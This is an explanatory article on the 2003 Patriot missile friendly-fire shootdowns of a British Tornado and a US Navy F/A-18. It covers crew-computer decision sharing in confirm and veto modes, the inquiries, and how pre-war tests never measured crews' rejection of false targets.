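# Patriot crews in tests and in combat: the 2003 friendly-fire shootdowns and the testing of weapons that need human confirmation

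## How did a Patriot crew and its computer share the decision to fire?

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based weapon against aircraft and missiles. It combines a radar, missile launchers and a truck-mounted control room, and a computer does most of the work of finding targets and guiding missiles to them. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, a British Tornado carrying Kevin Main and David Williams and a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Nathan White. All three men died. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the Patriot systems had wrongly identified both aircraft as enemy missiles. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted two fratricides (mistaken killings of one's own side) in only eleven engagements by US Patriot units; the other nine were successful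 shots at ballistic missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had studied the shootdowns for an Army general who wanted to know why the soldiers at the controls both times had trusted the computer so completely.

### The battery and the people above it

About 90 soldiers run a Patriot battery, according to *Patriot*, an overview from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), but very few of them take part in the decision to fire. Those few work in the engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a truck. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the field manual for the early system, describes the station as the only staffed part of the battery during an air battle.

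The station controls everything else by cable and radio. The radar stands on a trailer nearby. Its antenna does not rotate, so the crew turns the whole unit towards the expected threat, and the beam moves electronically across that sector. The radar searches for targets, tracks them, queries aircraft and guides the battery's own missiles, among other jobs. Older American systems needed nine radars for the same work. Everything the battery detects for itself comes through this one sensor, which makes the computer's picture harder to check. The battery also has up to eight launchers, each holding four older PAC-2 missiles, which explode near the target, or sixteen newer PAC-3 missiles, which hit it directly.

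The station has two consoles and a communications post. According to CSIS, today's tactical control officer approves targets and checks them against the rules of engagement, the tactical control assistant carries out the launch commands, and a communications operator handles the links to headquarters and the other batteries. The 1987 crew was similar, with an officer and an enlisted operator at the consoles and a second enlisted soldier on the radios.

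The battalion is one level up and has up to six batteries. Its control room, the information and coordination central, looks much like a battery's, with a tactical director and an assistant at its two consoles. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a manual chapter from before the PAC-3 missile entered service, describes how they communicate with the brigade above them. The directors at the two levels use one voice circuit to settle the identity of tracks, the assistants use another for engagements, and a third circuit carries data automatically. If a battery loses its link to the battalion, it can still exchange track data directly with neighbouring batteries.

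Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that Army units with large air-defence missiles work under Air Force operational control, and that the Air Force grants the authority to engage. In the first weeks of the 2003 war, however, a battery could fire in self-defence without asking for that authority. The battery that fired at the Tornado did so under this rule.

### From detection to launch

When an object enters the radar's sector and returns an echo, the computer opens a track, which is its record of what it treats as one object. It calculates the object's altitude, speed and trajectory and uses them to classify the track as an aircraft or one of several kinds of missile. Tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range, were Patriot's main assigned target in 2003, and the computer also predicts their point of impact. Anti-radiation missiles home on a radar's own emissions, so a track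 with that label means that the battery itself may be under attack. Both labels depend on how the object moves, so the computer can mislabel an aircraft that moves like a missile.

Classification settles what the object is. To determine whose it is, the system relies partly on IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer. The encrypted military version in 2003 was Mode 4. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-46*, a manual for troops with shoulder-fired missiles, describes how a simpler weapon uses IFF. The equipment sends a Mode 4 query first. If it does not receive the right answer, it tries again in Mode 3, where a reply marks the aircraft only as a possible friend. If that fails too, the soldier hears a string of short beeps, which mean "unknown", not "hostile". A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker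 evidence that it is an enemy, because its equipment may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong codes. If the computer has already labelled the track as a missile, the crew would expect silence anyway, because missiles do not answer IFF queries.

Patriot sorts tracks into more categories than the shoulder-fired weapon does. The 1987 U.S. Army manual lists six: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. Either the system or the operators can assign them. Even when the system does, people have already shaped the decision to fire, hours or days before any target appears. Battalion staff enter the identification criteria, the list of defended sites and the weapons control areas when they set the system up, and they normally send these settings to every battery by data link.

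The computer then ranks the targets by priority and shows them as icons on the operators' screens. In Hawley's diagram of the decision cycle, the operators do their main work at this stage. They bring in outside information, judge whether the track is hostile and a valid target, apply the rules of engagement and decide whether to engage. They may have very little time to decide. Hawley puts it at under ten seconds in the Tornado case.

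After the decision to fire, the computer takes over again. It sends a launch command, the launcher runs through an automatic countdown, and the radar acquires the missile in flight and maintains a data link with it. A PAC-2 missile relays the signals it receives from the target to the ground, where the computer calculates corrections. A PAC-3 missile switches on its own radar seeker for the last stretch. The crew can still abort the missile in flight, but an operator who has just accepted a target's label needs a new reason to doubt it.

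The crew and the computer had different information. The computer had constantly updated measurements of position, speed and path for many objects at once, along with any IFF replies. The operators saw mostly the conclusions it drew from this data. They also had voice circuits, and could draw on intelligence and early-warning broadcasts through the battalion. They knew the rules of engagement and what kind of attack their commanders expected. An operator might, for example, find it odd that a lone missile was coming from an area where the enemy had no launchers. The computer had no such context for judging a track, apart from the settings that staff had loaded beforehand.

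This division of labour depends on outside information reaching the crew. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that in 2003 it often did not. In the passages that MIT Technology Review quotes, the panel wrote that a battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone", with little or no contact with, for example, the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft. Such a crew has little other information with which to check the icon.

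### Confirm mode and veto mode

Patriot has two ways of engaging a target, and unit procedures determine which one the operators select. In semi-automatic operation (confirm mode), the computer detects and processes targets, but the system does not fire unless a person authorises the engagement. In automatic operation (veto mode), the system selects targets and fires on them unless a person stops it, and the operators mainly monitor.

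The crew and screens can be the same in both modes, but the result differs when nobody acts. A crew that hesitates in confirm mode may let a real missile through, while in veto mode the system fires at whatever the computer has picked, right or wrong. If the operators approve every nomination, though, confirm mode produces nearly the same shots as veto mode, only slightly later. Hawley makes the related argument that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated.

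Firing also depends on launcher status. A launcher on standby cannot fire, even when the system is in automatic mode, so an order to bring launchers back to "ready" can amount to an order to shoot. Confusion about this contributed to the loss of the F/A-18.

Patriot has an automatic mode because a ballistic missile engagement is too fast and too complicated for people to work through step by step, and a large salvo could overwhelm operators who tried. Hawley accepts this, but he criticizes how the Army used the mode and objects to the particular engagement logic Patriot was given. He once asked an engineer at the prime contractor where the rules for automatic engagement had come from, and the engineer said the company had adapted them from Safeguard.

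Safeguard, which the US deployed briefly in the 1970s, was the first operational American system for shooting down long-range ballistic missiles. It was designed to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission to begin, the computer ran the battle mostly without human input. Hawley thinks this design was reasonable for that job, because the risk of a mistaken shot mattered little compared with the risk of letting a nuclear warhead through. Patriot works much lower down, in cluttered airspace where friendly aircraft fly and where mistakes of classification and identification are much more likely. Hawley says the logic Patriot borrowed from Safeguard made its automatic mode mostly "all-or-none", with few "decision leverage points" where an operator can influence an engagement while the computer is running it.

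The Safeguard story rests on Hawley's memory of one conversation, and he offers no design document. His description of how the mode behaves has better support, since the U.S. Army described much the same arrangement in 1987, in which operators watch and can override but otherwise do little. "All-or-none" may be slightly too strong for 2003, because Hawley also writes of batteries in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which implies that a crew could apply automatic operation to one class of target.

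The Army originally told units not to use automatic mode. Studies that Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service in 1984 had suggested that its engagement rules were too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that they coped badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. The guidance changed after Patriot was used against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Defense Science Board described the operating protocol in 2003 as "largely automatic". The shootdowns are therefore evidence about veto mode at least as much as about confirm mode.

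### Wrong labels, empty tracks and the rejection rate

A computer can show a crew a wrong target in two ways. A misclassified track belongs to a real object but has the wrong label, as when the computer labels an aircraft as a missile. A false track corresponds to no real object and can result from electromagnetic interference between radars. Either becomes a false nomination when the computer presents it as a target to engage.

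Different checks catch misclassified tracks and false tracks. A misclassified track may be an aircraft that can answer an IFF query and that an air controller knows is there. A false track has no aircraft behind it to answer, so the useful evidence is that another radar covering the same piece of sky shows no missile there. A crew with no link to another radar cannot get that evidence, however alert it is.

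A PAC-3 missile fired at a false track, where there is no real target, may still hit an aircraft. Hawley believes the Navy lost its F/A-18 this way. In his account, the missile's seeker switched on to look for a ballistic missile that did not exist and locked on to the jet instead. Ten years earlier, he had described the F/A-18, like the Tornado, as misclassified. He does not explain the change, and the two accounts imply different things about what a more sceptical crew could have noticed.

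Whichever error occurs, the relevant measure of human control is the rejection rate, the share of false nominations that the crew refuses or stops in time. For example, a crew tested in confirm mode might face ten false nominations, refuse six and authorise four, then abort one of those four engagements while the missile is in flight. Its rejection rate would be 70 per cent, because it stopped seven of the ten. The calculation is the same in veto mode, except that the crew has to halt each engagement instead of withholding approval.

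Besides the rejection rate, a tester has to count the real missiles that the crew wrongly turned down, because a crew that refused everything would score 100 per cent and leave the troops it was protecting without a defence. The rejection rate is also different from the 18 per cent that Hawley gives for Iraq, which is two fratricides out of eleven engagements. The system fired in all eleven. To calculate a rejection rate, one would also need the number of false nominations that crews refused, which a count of engagements leaves out.

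## What did the crews face in the incidents of 2003?

Coalition aircraft flew more than 41,000 sorties during the invasion, according to the U.S. Army's December 2004 statement *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. The Army deployed 41 Patriot batteries for the war, and allied countries deployed another 13. Pilots knew that these batteries could endanger them. UPI (2003) reported that Nathan White named American Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home. By the time he died on 2 April, a Patriot battery had already shot down the Tornado, and an American F-16 had fired on a Patriot radar.

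The full reports of the American inquiries are classified. The public record consists mostly of short official summaries, press coverage of them, and the writings of Hawley, who read documents from the inquiries and interviewed people around Fort Bliss, then the home of Army air defence.

### The Tornado, 23 March

The fullest official account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). It summarises the work of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, which had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at just under 18,000 feet when the missile struck at 2.48 am local time on 23 March. It was still 22 March by the clock the British used, so both dates appear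 in the literature.

The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* (2003) described the crew's screens as showing a digital map with icons for friend, foe and unknown. A symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile heading directly towards the battery. An IFF query to the track brought no reply, and the crew launched.

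The computer had applied its rules correctly, but the rules were very broad. They were based on the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent into Ali Al Salem fitted them. The board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

A missing IFF reply was one of the characteristics the computer used to identify hostile missiles. The crew's IFF check was therefore a poor test of the computer's classification, and an operator who took the lack of a reply as confirmation was counting the same evidence twice. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

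The Tornado's crew did not know that its IFF was not working. Ground crew had checked Mode 4 before engine start and found it working. A British unit with Rapier anti-aircraft missiles, which regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, logged no fault. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The board thought a power supply failure was the most likely cause, and investigators learned that some failures of this kind might not show up in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times, and the board ruled out the possibility that he had turned the IFF off. There were procedures for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could follow them only if it knew about the failure.

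All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor and suggested that the battery's poor communications had made the codes harder to obtain. How much the codes would have helped depends on the fault in the aircraft. If a power failure had disabled all its IFF equipment, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

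The battery had poor communications because its own equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach its battalion only through a radio relay with a nearby battery that had voice and data links, so it lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The picture might, for example, have shown the other Tornado of the pair going home to the same base. Other units had this problem too. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quoted an internal Army briefing that called communications a "choke point" and noted that some units did not have continuous access to the shared air picture.

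Even without a radio, the crew had one reason to doubt the label. Anti-radiation missiles are usually launched from aircraft, so the label implied that an Iraqi aircraft had taken off and fired one. The Los Angeles Times quoted the view that the coalition controlled the skies so completely that almost any aircraft there had to be American or British. That made a real attack of this type unlikely, but an operator would have had to work this out quickly, in the middle of the night, with a missile symbol heading for his own position. The crew's training had also concentrated on generic threats.

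The computer's classification gave the crew a reason to fire and, because the battery could fire in self-defence, the authority to do so without asking anyone. The board judged the self-defence rules not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft.

US Central Command, which ran the war, reached a narrower conclusion. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported its finding that Patriot misidentified the Tornado because the aircraft's transponder, the device that answers IFF queries, had failed. The command also found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. It found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined. The British board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it listed the classification criteria, the rules themselves, firing doctrine, training and the battery's isolation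 as contributory factors. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

The two inquiries shared their evidence, so they probably differed more over emphasis than over what had happened. The British explanation is more complete, because a broken transponder explains why the aircraft did not identify itself but not why the computer classified it as a missile when it was on its way to land. The board found that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures, although early reports had suggested that it missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft. The board added that the planners might have chosen a different route if they had considered the Patriot positions.

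### How long did the Tornado decision take, and who made it?

Hawley puts the decision at under ten seconds. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from when the computer classified the track as an anti-radiation missile to when the aircraft was destroyed. That figure should be longer than the others because it includes the Patriot missile's flight. The other two may differ because Hawley meant the time the crew took to decide and the ministry meant the time available, but the ministry published no timeline that would settle this.

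If the crew had only ten seconds, it could do little more than read the symbol and note the missing reply. With a minute, it could at least have tried to reach the neighbouring battery over the relay. Even without an answer, waiting might have been enough, because the board believed the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. If the crew had sixty seconds and fired after ten, it left most of its time unused, which fits the board's finding that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

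The one-minute figure has better support, given the evidence the board had. A report in The Times, which the AI Incident Database reposted, also mentions a minute, but it should not count as independent confirmation. It puts the aircraft about 16 miles from the battery and gives this as one minute's flying time, which would mean a speed of 960 miles an hour. That is well above the speed of sound and would be unusual for a jet returning to land.

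The official accounts do not specify which mode the battery was in when it shot down the Tornado. If the crew authorised the shot, the incident was a failure of confirm mode, and if the battery was in automatic mode, it was a failure of veto mode. FlightGlobal (2004) wrote that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but this referred to its communications problem rather than to how it fired. In the British summary, "autonomous" means that the battery was operating without direct links to its battalion.

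The wording of both official findings favours confirm mode over an automatic launch, because it attributes the firing to the crews. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew "launched the missile" and considered what would have happened had it "delayed firing". Central Command also said that the crew fired.

Some evidence suggests that the system may have fired without the crew's approval. The Defense Science Board described the operating protocol as largely automatic, and Hawley writes that a measure introduced after the Tornado's loss allowed the system to "remain" in automatic mode, which suggests that automatic operation was already normal. But he also describes batteries that were in automatic mode specifically for ballistic missiles, and such a battery might still have required approval to fire at an anti-radiation missile. The crew most likely did authorise the shot, but the public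 evidence does not prove it. Proof would require a log of the operators' console actions.

### The F-16, 24 March

The next day a real anti-radiation missile, fired by an American F-16, hit a Patriot radar. The Associated Press reported that the battery's radar had locked on to the F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot responded by firing the missile, an AGM-88, which damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt. Some later accounts describe greater damage. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, writes that the pilot destroyed the battery, but Central Command's spokesman at the time mentioned only damage to the radar.

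Government Executive added that the crew had left the system on automatic so they could take cover, and that the radar had mistaken the jet for an enemy. The magazine gave no source for this, and neither outlet reported that the battery had fired. If the story is right, nobody was at the console to reject the nomination. The Army briefing that the magazine obtained recommended operating such systems manually and making every effort to avoid "autonomous fire units".

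### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted some protection against another mistaken launch without giving up automatic engagement. According to Hawley, they had batteries stay in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, which blocked any launch. He thinks they wanted a "second look" before the system engaged.

The measure was in force on the evening that White and another F/A-18 pilot passed near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to their carrier, the USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) described the sequence from a summary that Central Command had just released. One battery identified White's jet as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's control room, which designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected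 the jet and mistook it for a missile. This second crew concluded that the missile was aimed at their battery and the unit it was defending.

Unlike the Tornado crew, these crews were in contact with other units, but this made matters worse. The command found that the matching reports left operators in all three places "increasingly confident" that they were detecting the same missile and that the threat was real. Each report seemed to be independent evidence for the others. But both batteries had the same type of radar and software, so the same error could easily occur in both, and the control room was relying on what the batteries had sent it. The Washington Post does not report how long the exchange took.

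Accounts of the order that followed differ. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's version, the tactical director in the battalion control room said "Bring your launchers to ready", but he only wanted them prepared in case he decided to engage. He either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The computer had already selected its target and needed only a launcher, so the first one available fired.

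The two versions may describe the same order. According to an online copy of NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, Central Command's summary referred to an order that put the battery in "launch status", which a reporter could reasonably have shortened to an order to launch. The copy is unofficial and its publisher says it reformatted the text, so the exact phrase deserves little weight. According to the same copy, the command also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the copy gives no further detail.

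Hawley's version is more specific and explains how an experienced chain of command could fire without anyone clearly deciding to. If he is right, this was a failure of veto mode with an improvised confirmation step added. In ordinary confirm mode, authorising an engagement has only one meaning. Under the standby arrangement, the order to ready the launchers could be either routine preparation or final permission to fire, depending on a mode setting at another site, and the tactical director gave that permission without knowing it.

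Another weakness of the "second look" was that standby gave people more time before a launch but no new information. Operators who spent that time looking at the same track on the same kind of screen could easily become more certain of the same mistake.

### Was the jet misclassified, or was there a false track?

Central Command's summary, as reported, matches Hawley's 2007 account, in which the crews mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. His 2017 account instead describes a false track, which it attributes to electromagnetic interference between radars.

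According to Ding, when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce such "ghost tracks", showing the trajectory of a ballistic missile that was not there. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, proposed in 2004 that overlapping radars were creating false missile tracks. He inferred this from outside the investigation, and it was not an official finding. Ding applies the explanation only to the F/A-18. In the Tornado case, the track belonged to a real aircraft, and the F-16 case does not fit the explanation either.

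The Washington Post noted that Central Command's summary did not explain how operators could confuse a plane's radar profile with that of a much faster missile. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, had made a similar objection in the Los Angeles Times soon after the shootdown, arguing that Patriot should be able to tell relatively slow aircraft from fast rockets. Interference would explain the confusion if the track never followed the jet's own movement.

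Hawley cites no document for the interference finding in his 2017 account, written fourteen years after the event. Central Command had far better access to the data but released only a summary. The false-track version is plausible and the more informative of the two, but it has not been publicly confirmed.

The two versions could also both be true. On Ding's description, both radars would have been following a real aircraft, and the overlap between them would have produced the false trajectory. An investigator could then truthfully report that two batteries had detected the jet and taken it for a missile, and an engineer that the missile track was false. In that case the second battery's report was worth even less as confirmation, because its radar was helping to cause the error. Checking a suspicious track against another radar would work only if that radar was not part of the interference.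 A radar plane watching the friendly traffic would have provided much better confirmation than a second Patriot.

### The proposed reprimand and the loss of engagement authority

According to Hawley, an Army board of inquiry recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer reprimand, a formal rebuke from a general, for not terminating the engagement. The board believed there was enough evidence after launch for him to abort the missile.

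Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past mistake as more avoidable once its outcome is known. He thought the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do. He also doubted that the launch crew, which had fired at what the system presented as a ballistic missile, knew for certain that it had engaged an F/A-18.

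The reprimand apparently led to no further action. When Central Command published its summary in December 2004, its spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers personally responsible.

The charge of hindsight bias is hard to judge without the board's evidence. Even if the board was right that data contradicting the missile label had reached the system before impact, the tactical director may not have been able to find it, understand it and act on it in the time left. If Hawley's account of the order is correct, the director first had to realise that a missile he had not meant to fire was in the air. But reviewers who know the outcome can still be right about what was on the screen. A fair way to settle the dispute would have been to show the same data to other tactical directors who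 did not know the outcome and count how many aborted.

The consequences were more severe for Patriot than for the officer. Hawley writes that after the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force withdrew all engagement authority from Patriot units, including the right to fire in self-defence. A battery could then shoot only with specific approval from the Air Force controlling authority.

This put a person outside the battery, with access to a wider air picture, between the computer's label and a launch. It also made Patriot nearly useless against ballistic missiles, because they often arrive too quickly for such a request. Hawley concludes that the decision took Patriot out of the fight. No Patriot fired again during the invasion and, luckily, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles. The episode shows that the Air Force could prevent further mistaken launches, but not whether its controllers would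 have been better than the crews at separating false nominations from real ones. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

### What would a successful rejection have required?

The simplest way for the Patriot crew to reject the Tornado as a target was to wait. If the board was right about the changing flight path, holding fire for part of the available minute would probably have been enough, even with no radio and no working IFF on the aircraft. But the crew's instructions favored firing, and to wait it needed to know that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were loose and that the missing IFF reply added little support to that classification. It also needed to accept a risk to itself, because every second of delay would have brought a real missile closer to the radar that the crew and the troops it was protecting depended on.

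In the F/A-18 case, the best opportunity to prevent the shootdown came while the launchers were still on standby. The tactical director had to know that his batteries were in automatic mode and would therefore fire once the launchers were made ready. While the launchers stayed on standby, he could have asked for a check from a sensor other than a Patriot radar, or asked air controllers whether any friendly aircraft were near the track. Asking about friendly aircraft would have been useful even if the missile track was false, because the jet was at risk either way. After the missile launched, he had to notice the unintended launch, act against the apparent agreement of two batteries and his own control room, and give an abort order within seconds.

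In one reported case, someone rejected a false target in time. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for a Dallas television station, described a near miss in which a Navy F-18 appeared on a crew's screen as a ballistic missile. It credited the catch to a contractor employed by Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, who shouted "Don't shoot!" The aircraft survived. This single press account does not establish how often crews caught such errors.

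## What had tests shown before the war, and what did they assume about crews?

Before 2003, the Army put Patriot through several operational tests, in which ordinary soldiers operate a system under conditions meant to resemble combat. Such tests are the obvious way to find out how often crews catch the computer's mistakes. The Patriot tests showed that the computer could mislabel aircraft, but apparently not whether a crew would notice the error.

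### Evidence about the computer

Hawley writes that a series of operational tests revealed problems with how Patriot's automated engagement logic classified air targets. He does not name the tests or give an error rate. Ding's *Machine Failing* quotes a more specific account from Paul Scharre, who has written a book on autonomous weapons: operational testing had identified the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operator training. The same error led to the loss of the Tornado. The quoted passage has no date or count, so testers may have seen the error once or many times.

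*Test and Evaluation Plan (TEP) for the Patriot Advanced Capability-3 (PAC-3) Configuration-2* (Ash, Coard and colleagues, 1996) describes a test, planned for May and June 1996, of an upgrade called Configuration 2. Among other changes, the upgrade added software to recognise anti-radiation missiles, and the aircraft that might carry them, partly by how they flew. Three batteries and a battalion control room would run three 72-hour exercises around Fort Bliss, with real aircraft playing both sides. Nine battery crews would also each work through a scripted battle at least twice in a simulator, which would simulate the ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. At the end, one battery would fire at two real targets, a missile and a drone.

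The testers did plan to measure how accurately the system classified targets. They would record the shares of ballistic missiles and of other targets that it evaluated correctly, the share of those other targets that it correctly identified as friend, hostile or unknown, and the share of anti-radiation missiles that it classified correctly. The public version leaves the required percentages blank because they are classified information.

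As worded in the plan, the measure for anti-radiation missiles counted real missiles that received the right label, so software that gave this label to every fast, descending aircraft would have scored perfectly. The wider measure for non-ballistic targets might have revealed such mislabelling of aircraft, depending on how the testers scored it. The testers also planned to count how many simulated attacks by anti-radiation missiles a battery survived. Criteria as broad as those the British board later criticised would have improved that result too.

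The evaluators would answer the main question, on mission performance, favourably if the upgraded system evaluated and intercepted targets better than the older version, and they would use other data and "military judgment" in support. The upgraded system could therefore pass and still mislabel aircraft, as long as it did so less often than the older version.

The mix of aircraft also differed greatly from that in Iraq. The plan's table of live aircraft adds up to 188 hostile appearances and 28 friendly ones, or nearly seven to one. The Defense Science Board (2005) put the ratio in the 2003 war at 4,000 coalition sorties for every enemy ballistic missile. Flying mostly hostile aircraft makes sense for testing whether a system can shoot them down, but testers learn little from it about rare errors against friendly aircraft.

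Even if Patriot had handled all 28 friendly appearances correctly, the test could not have ruled out an error rate of just under 10 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A system that made errors 10 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 28 right (0.9^28 ≈ 0.05). Friendly and enemy aircraft can both be mistaken for missiles, so it is fairer to count all 216 appearances, but even a perfect score on those would only lower the limit to about 1.4 per cent. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft during the war, so an error far too rare to show up in the test could still have caused a shootdown.

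Simulators can provide many more trials than live flights. After the war, the Pentagon's operational test office wrote in its fiscal year 2005 report, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulators that could present realistic numbers of targets, "including friendly aircraft". The office also recommended testing Patriot in joint exercises with many types of aircraft.

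Ash and colleagues also specified that crews would engage aircraft in semi-automatic mode and ballistic missiles in automatic mode. If batteries kept this arrangement in 2003, mislabelling an aircraft as a ballistic missile could change what the crew had to do as well as what it saw. The system would fire unless the crew vetoed the engagement, instead of firing only if the crew confirmed it.

The public account of the 1996 test's outcome is brief. The Pentagon test office's entry for fiscal year 1998, DOT&E's *PATRIOT PAC-3 Missile System*, notes that the test was "successfully conducted" but gives no figures for classification or crew decisions.

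### The postponed measure of erroneous engagements

The requirement most relevant to fratricide set a maximum percentage, also classified, for "erroneous engagements". Instead of checking it in 1996, Ash and colleagues left it to a later operational test, when Patriot would have better classification software. Waiting was reasonable if the old software was about to be replaced, but Configuration 2 went into service in the meantime. In 1998, the Army also decided to field the later classification upgrade after a technical qualification test. DOT&E reported that there was no dedicated operational test that year, and it expected the full operational test to verify the upgrade afterwards.

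That test took place before a production decision the Army had scheduled for September 2002. FlightGlobal's *Overcoming recent test failures will be crucial to US ballistic missile defence* described a "string of failures" in it. According to FlightGlobal, the PAC-3 missile had passed 11 development tests, and the Army planned further firings to demonstrate its fixes. The Army learned that success in development tests did not guarantee success in operational ones. Hawley, Ding and the Defense Science Board's public summary cite no test results on erroneous engagements.

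Even if the Army measured them, the percentage would not measure how often crews rejected the computer's false nominations. Two erroneous engagements in 100 could mean that the computer made two false nominations and crews accepted both, or that it made 20 and crews rejected 18. Crews would have been much of a safeguard only in the second case.

### What exercises had shown about IFF

Mode 4 was another known weakness. The Defense Science Board wrote that it performed very poorly in the war and that this was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had shown the same thing. The public summary does not name the exercises or give a failure rate, and the full report is classified. The panel also heard a briefing on the work of the Joint Combat Identification Evaluation Team, but the summary gives only the briefing's title.

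With the actual Mode 4 failure rate from the exercises, the Army could have told crews how much weight to give a missing reply. If Mode 4 had failed on 1 per cent of friendly flights, and there were 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, 40 friendly flights would have given no reply for every missile. Crews could have distinguished most of these flights from missiles by their speed and path, but not by the missing reply.

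### What did the tests measure about crews?

Specialists in the Army's Manpower and Personnel Integration (MANPRINT) programme assess whether soldiers can operate and maintain a system, how many people it needs, what training they require and whether it is safe. The Army established the programme in the mid-1980s, after it had fielded Patriot.

The official who represented Patriot's users in the Army's training command asked how specialists could have worked on the system for more than 20 years and missed the problems Hawley was describing. To answer this, Hawley and his colleagues reviewed the MANPRINT work on Patriot, using the available assessments and test reports back to the mid-1980s. The early ones concentrated on what Hawley calls "1472 issues", after MIL-STD-1472, the military design standard for things like controls, displays and symbols. They also relied heavily on "user juries",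 which were panels of recognised experts who answered evaluators' questionnaires and interview questions.

Hawley accepts these methods as part of an assessment but objects that they hardly changed as Patriot did. In his account, the early system was only one step beyond its predecessor, Hawk, and its operators worked it in a fairly traditional way. Later upgrades automated more of the work and left the operators to supervise the computer. The assessments of those upgrades did not discuss whether people could do this well. They also did not mention the 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes, a Navy ship with a highly automated air-defence system, although human-factors researchers had written about it widely.

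The 1996 plan mostly fits this description. Ash and colleagues listed mission performance as a "critical" issue and MANPRINT as an "additional" one. Evaluators would check whether the upgrade required more staff, whether training made operators proficient enough, and whether people of nearly all sizes could use the equipment while wearing chemical protective clothing. They would assess the equipment's design and user-friendliness through surveys and questionnaires. Observers would also judge how well operators performed critical tasks, so the evaluation did not depend entirely on opinion. But operator proficiency was only supporting evidence, and the MANPRINT issue would count as met if the measures of equipment design and of health and safety showed no degradation.

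Some of the other measures involved crew decisions. One was the probability of a "successful launch decision", and another was the proportion of successful engagements that operators started themselves at closer range. Their names suggest that both concerned engagements that went ahead. None of the mission-performance or MANPRINT measures in the plan counted the false nominations that a crew refused. The crews may still have influenced the identification scores, because the plan included both manual and automatic identification. But a combined score would not show whether the operators had corrected the computer or agreed with it.

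### Why a questionnaire cannot produce a rejection rate

Suppose a crew receives ten false nominations in an exercise, stops four and approves six. If an evaluator asks afterwards whether the display helped them to recognise false targets, the operators can report only the four they caught, because they still think the other six were missiles. They may honestly give the system a high mark even though they approved most of the false nominations.

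A panel of experts can judge whether a symbol is legible or a menu is confusing, but it can only guess how often a tired crew will disbelieve a clear symbol. Hawley adds that operators who are new to a system's functions often "don't know what they don't know". Questionnaires would be more useful alongside a measurement of how often crews miss errors, because they could help explain why crews missed particular ones.

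### The assumption that crews would compensate

Hawley's central finding is that the Army knew that track classification was unreliable and assumed that operators would compensate. He writes that this assumption "was never verified empirically during testing".

The expected number of wrongful engagements is the number of false nominations multiplied by (1 − *r*), where *r* is the proportion of false nominations that the crew rejects. If the computer makes 20 false nominations, a crew that rejects 95 per cent of them will let one through on average, and a crew that rejects half will let through ten. Tests of the computer provided information about the number of false nominations, but according to Hawley, the Army had only an assumption about *r*.

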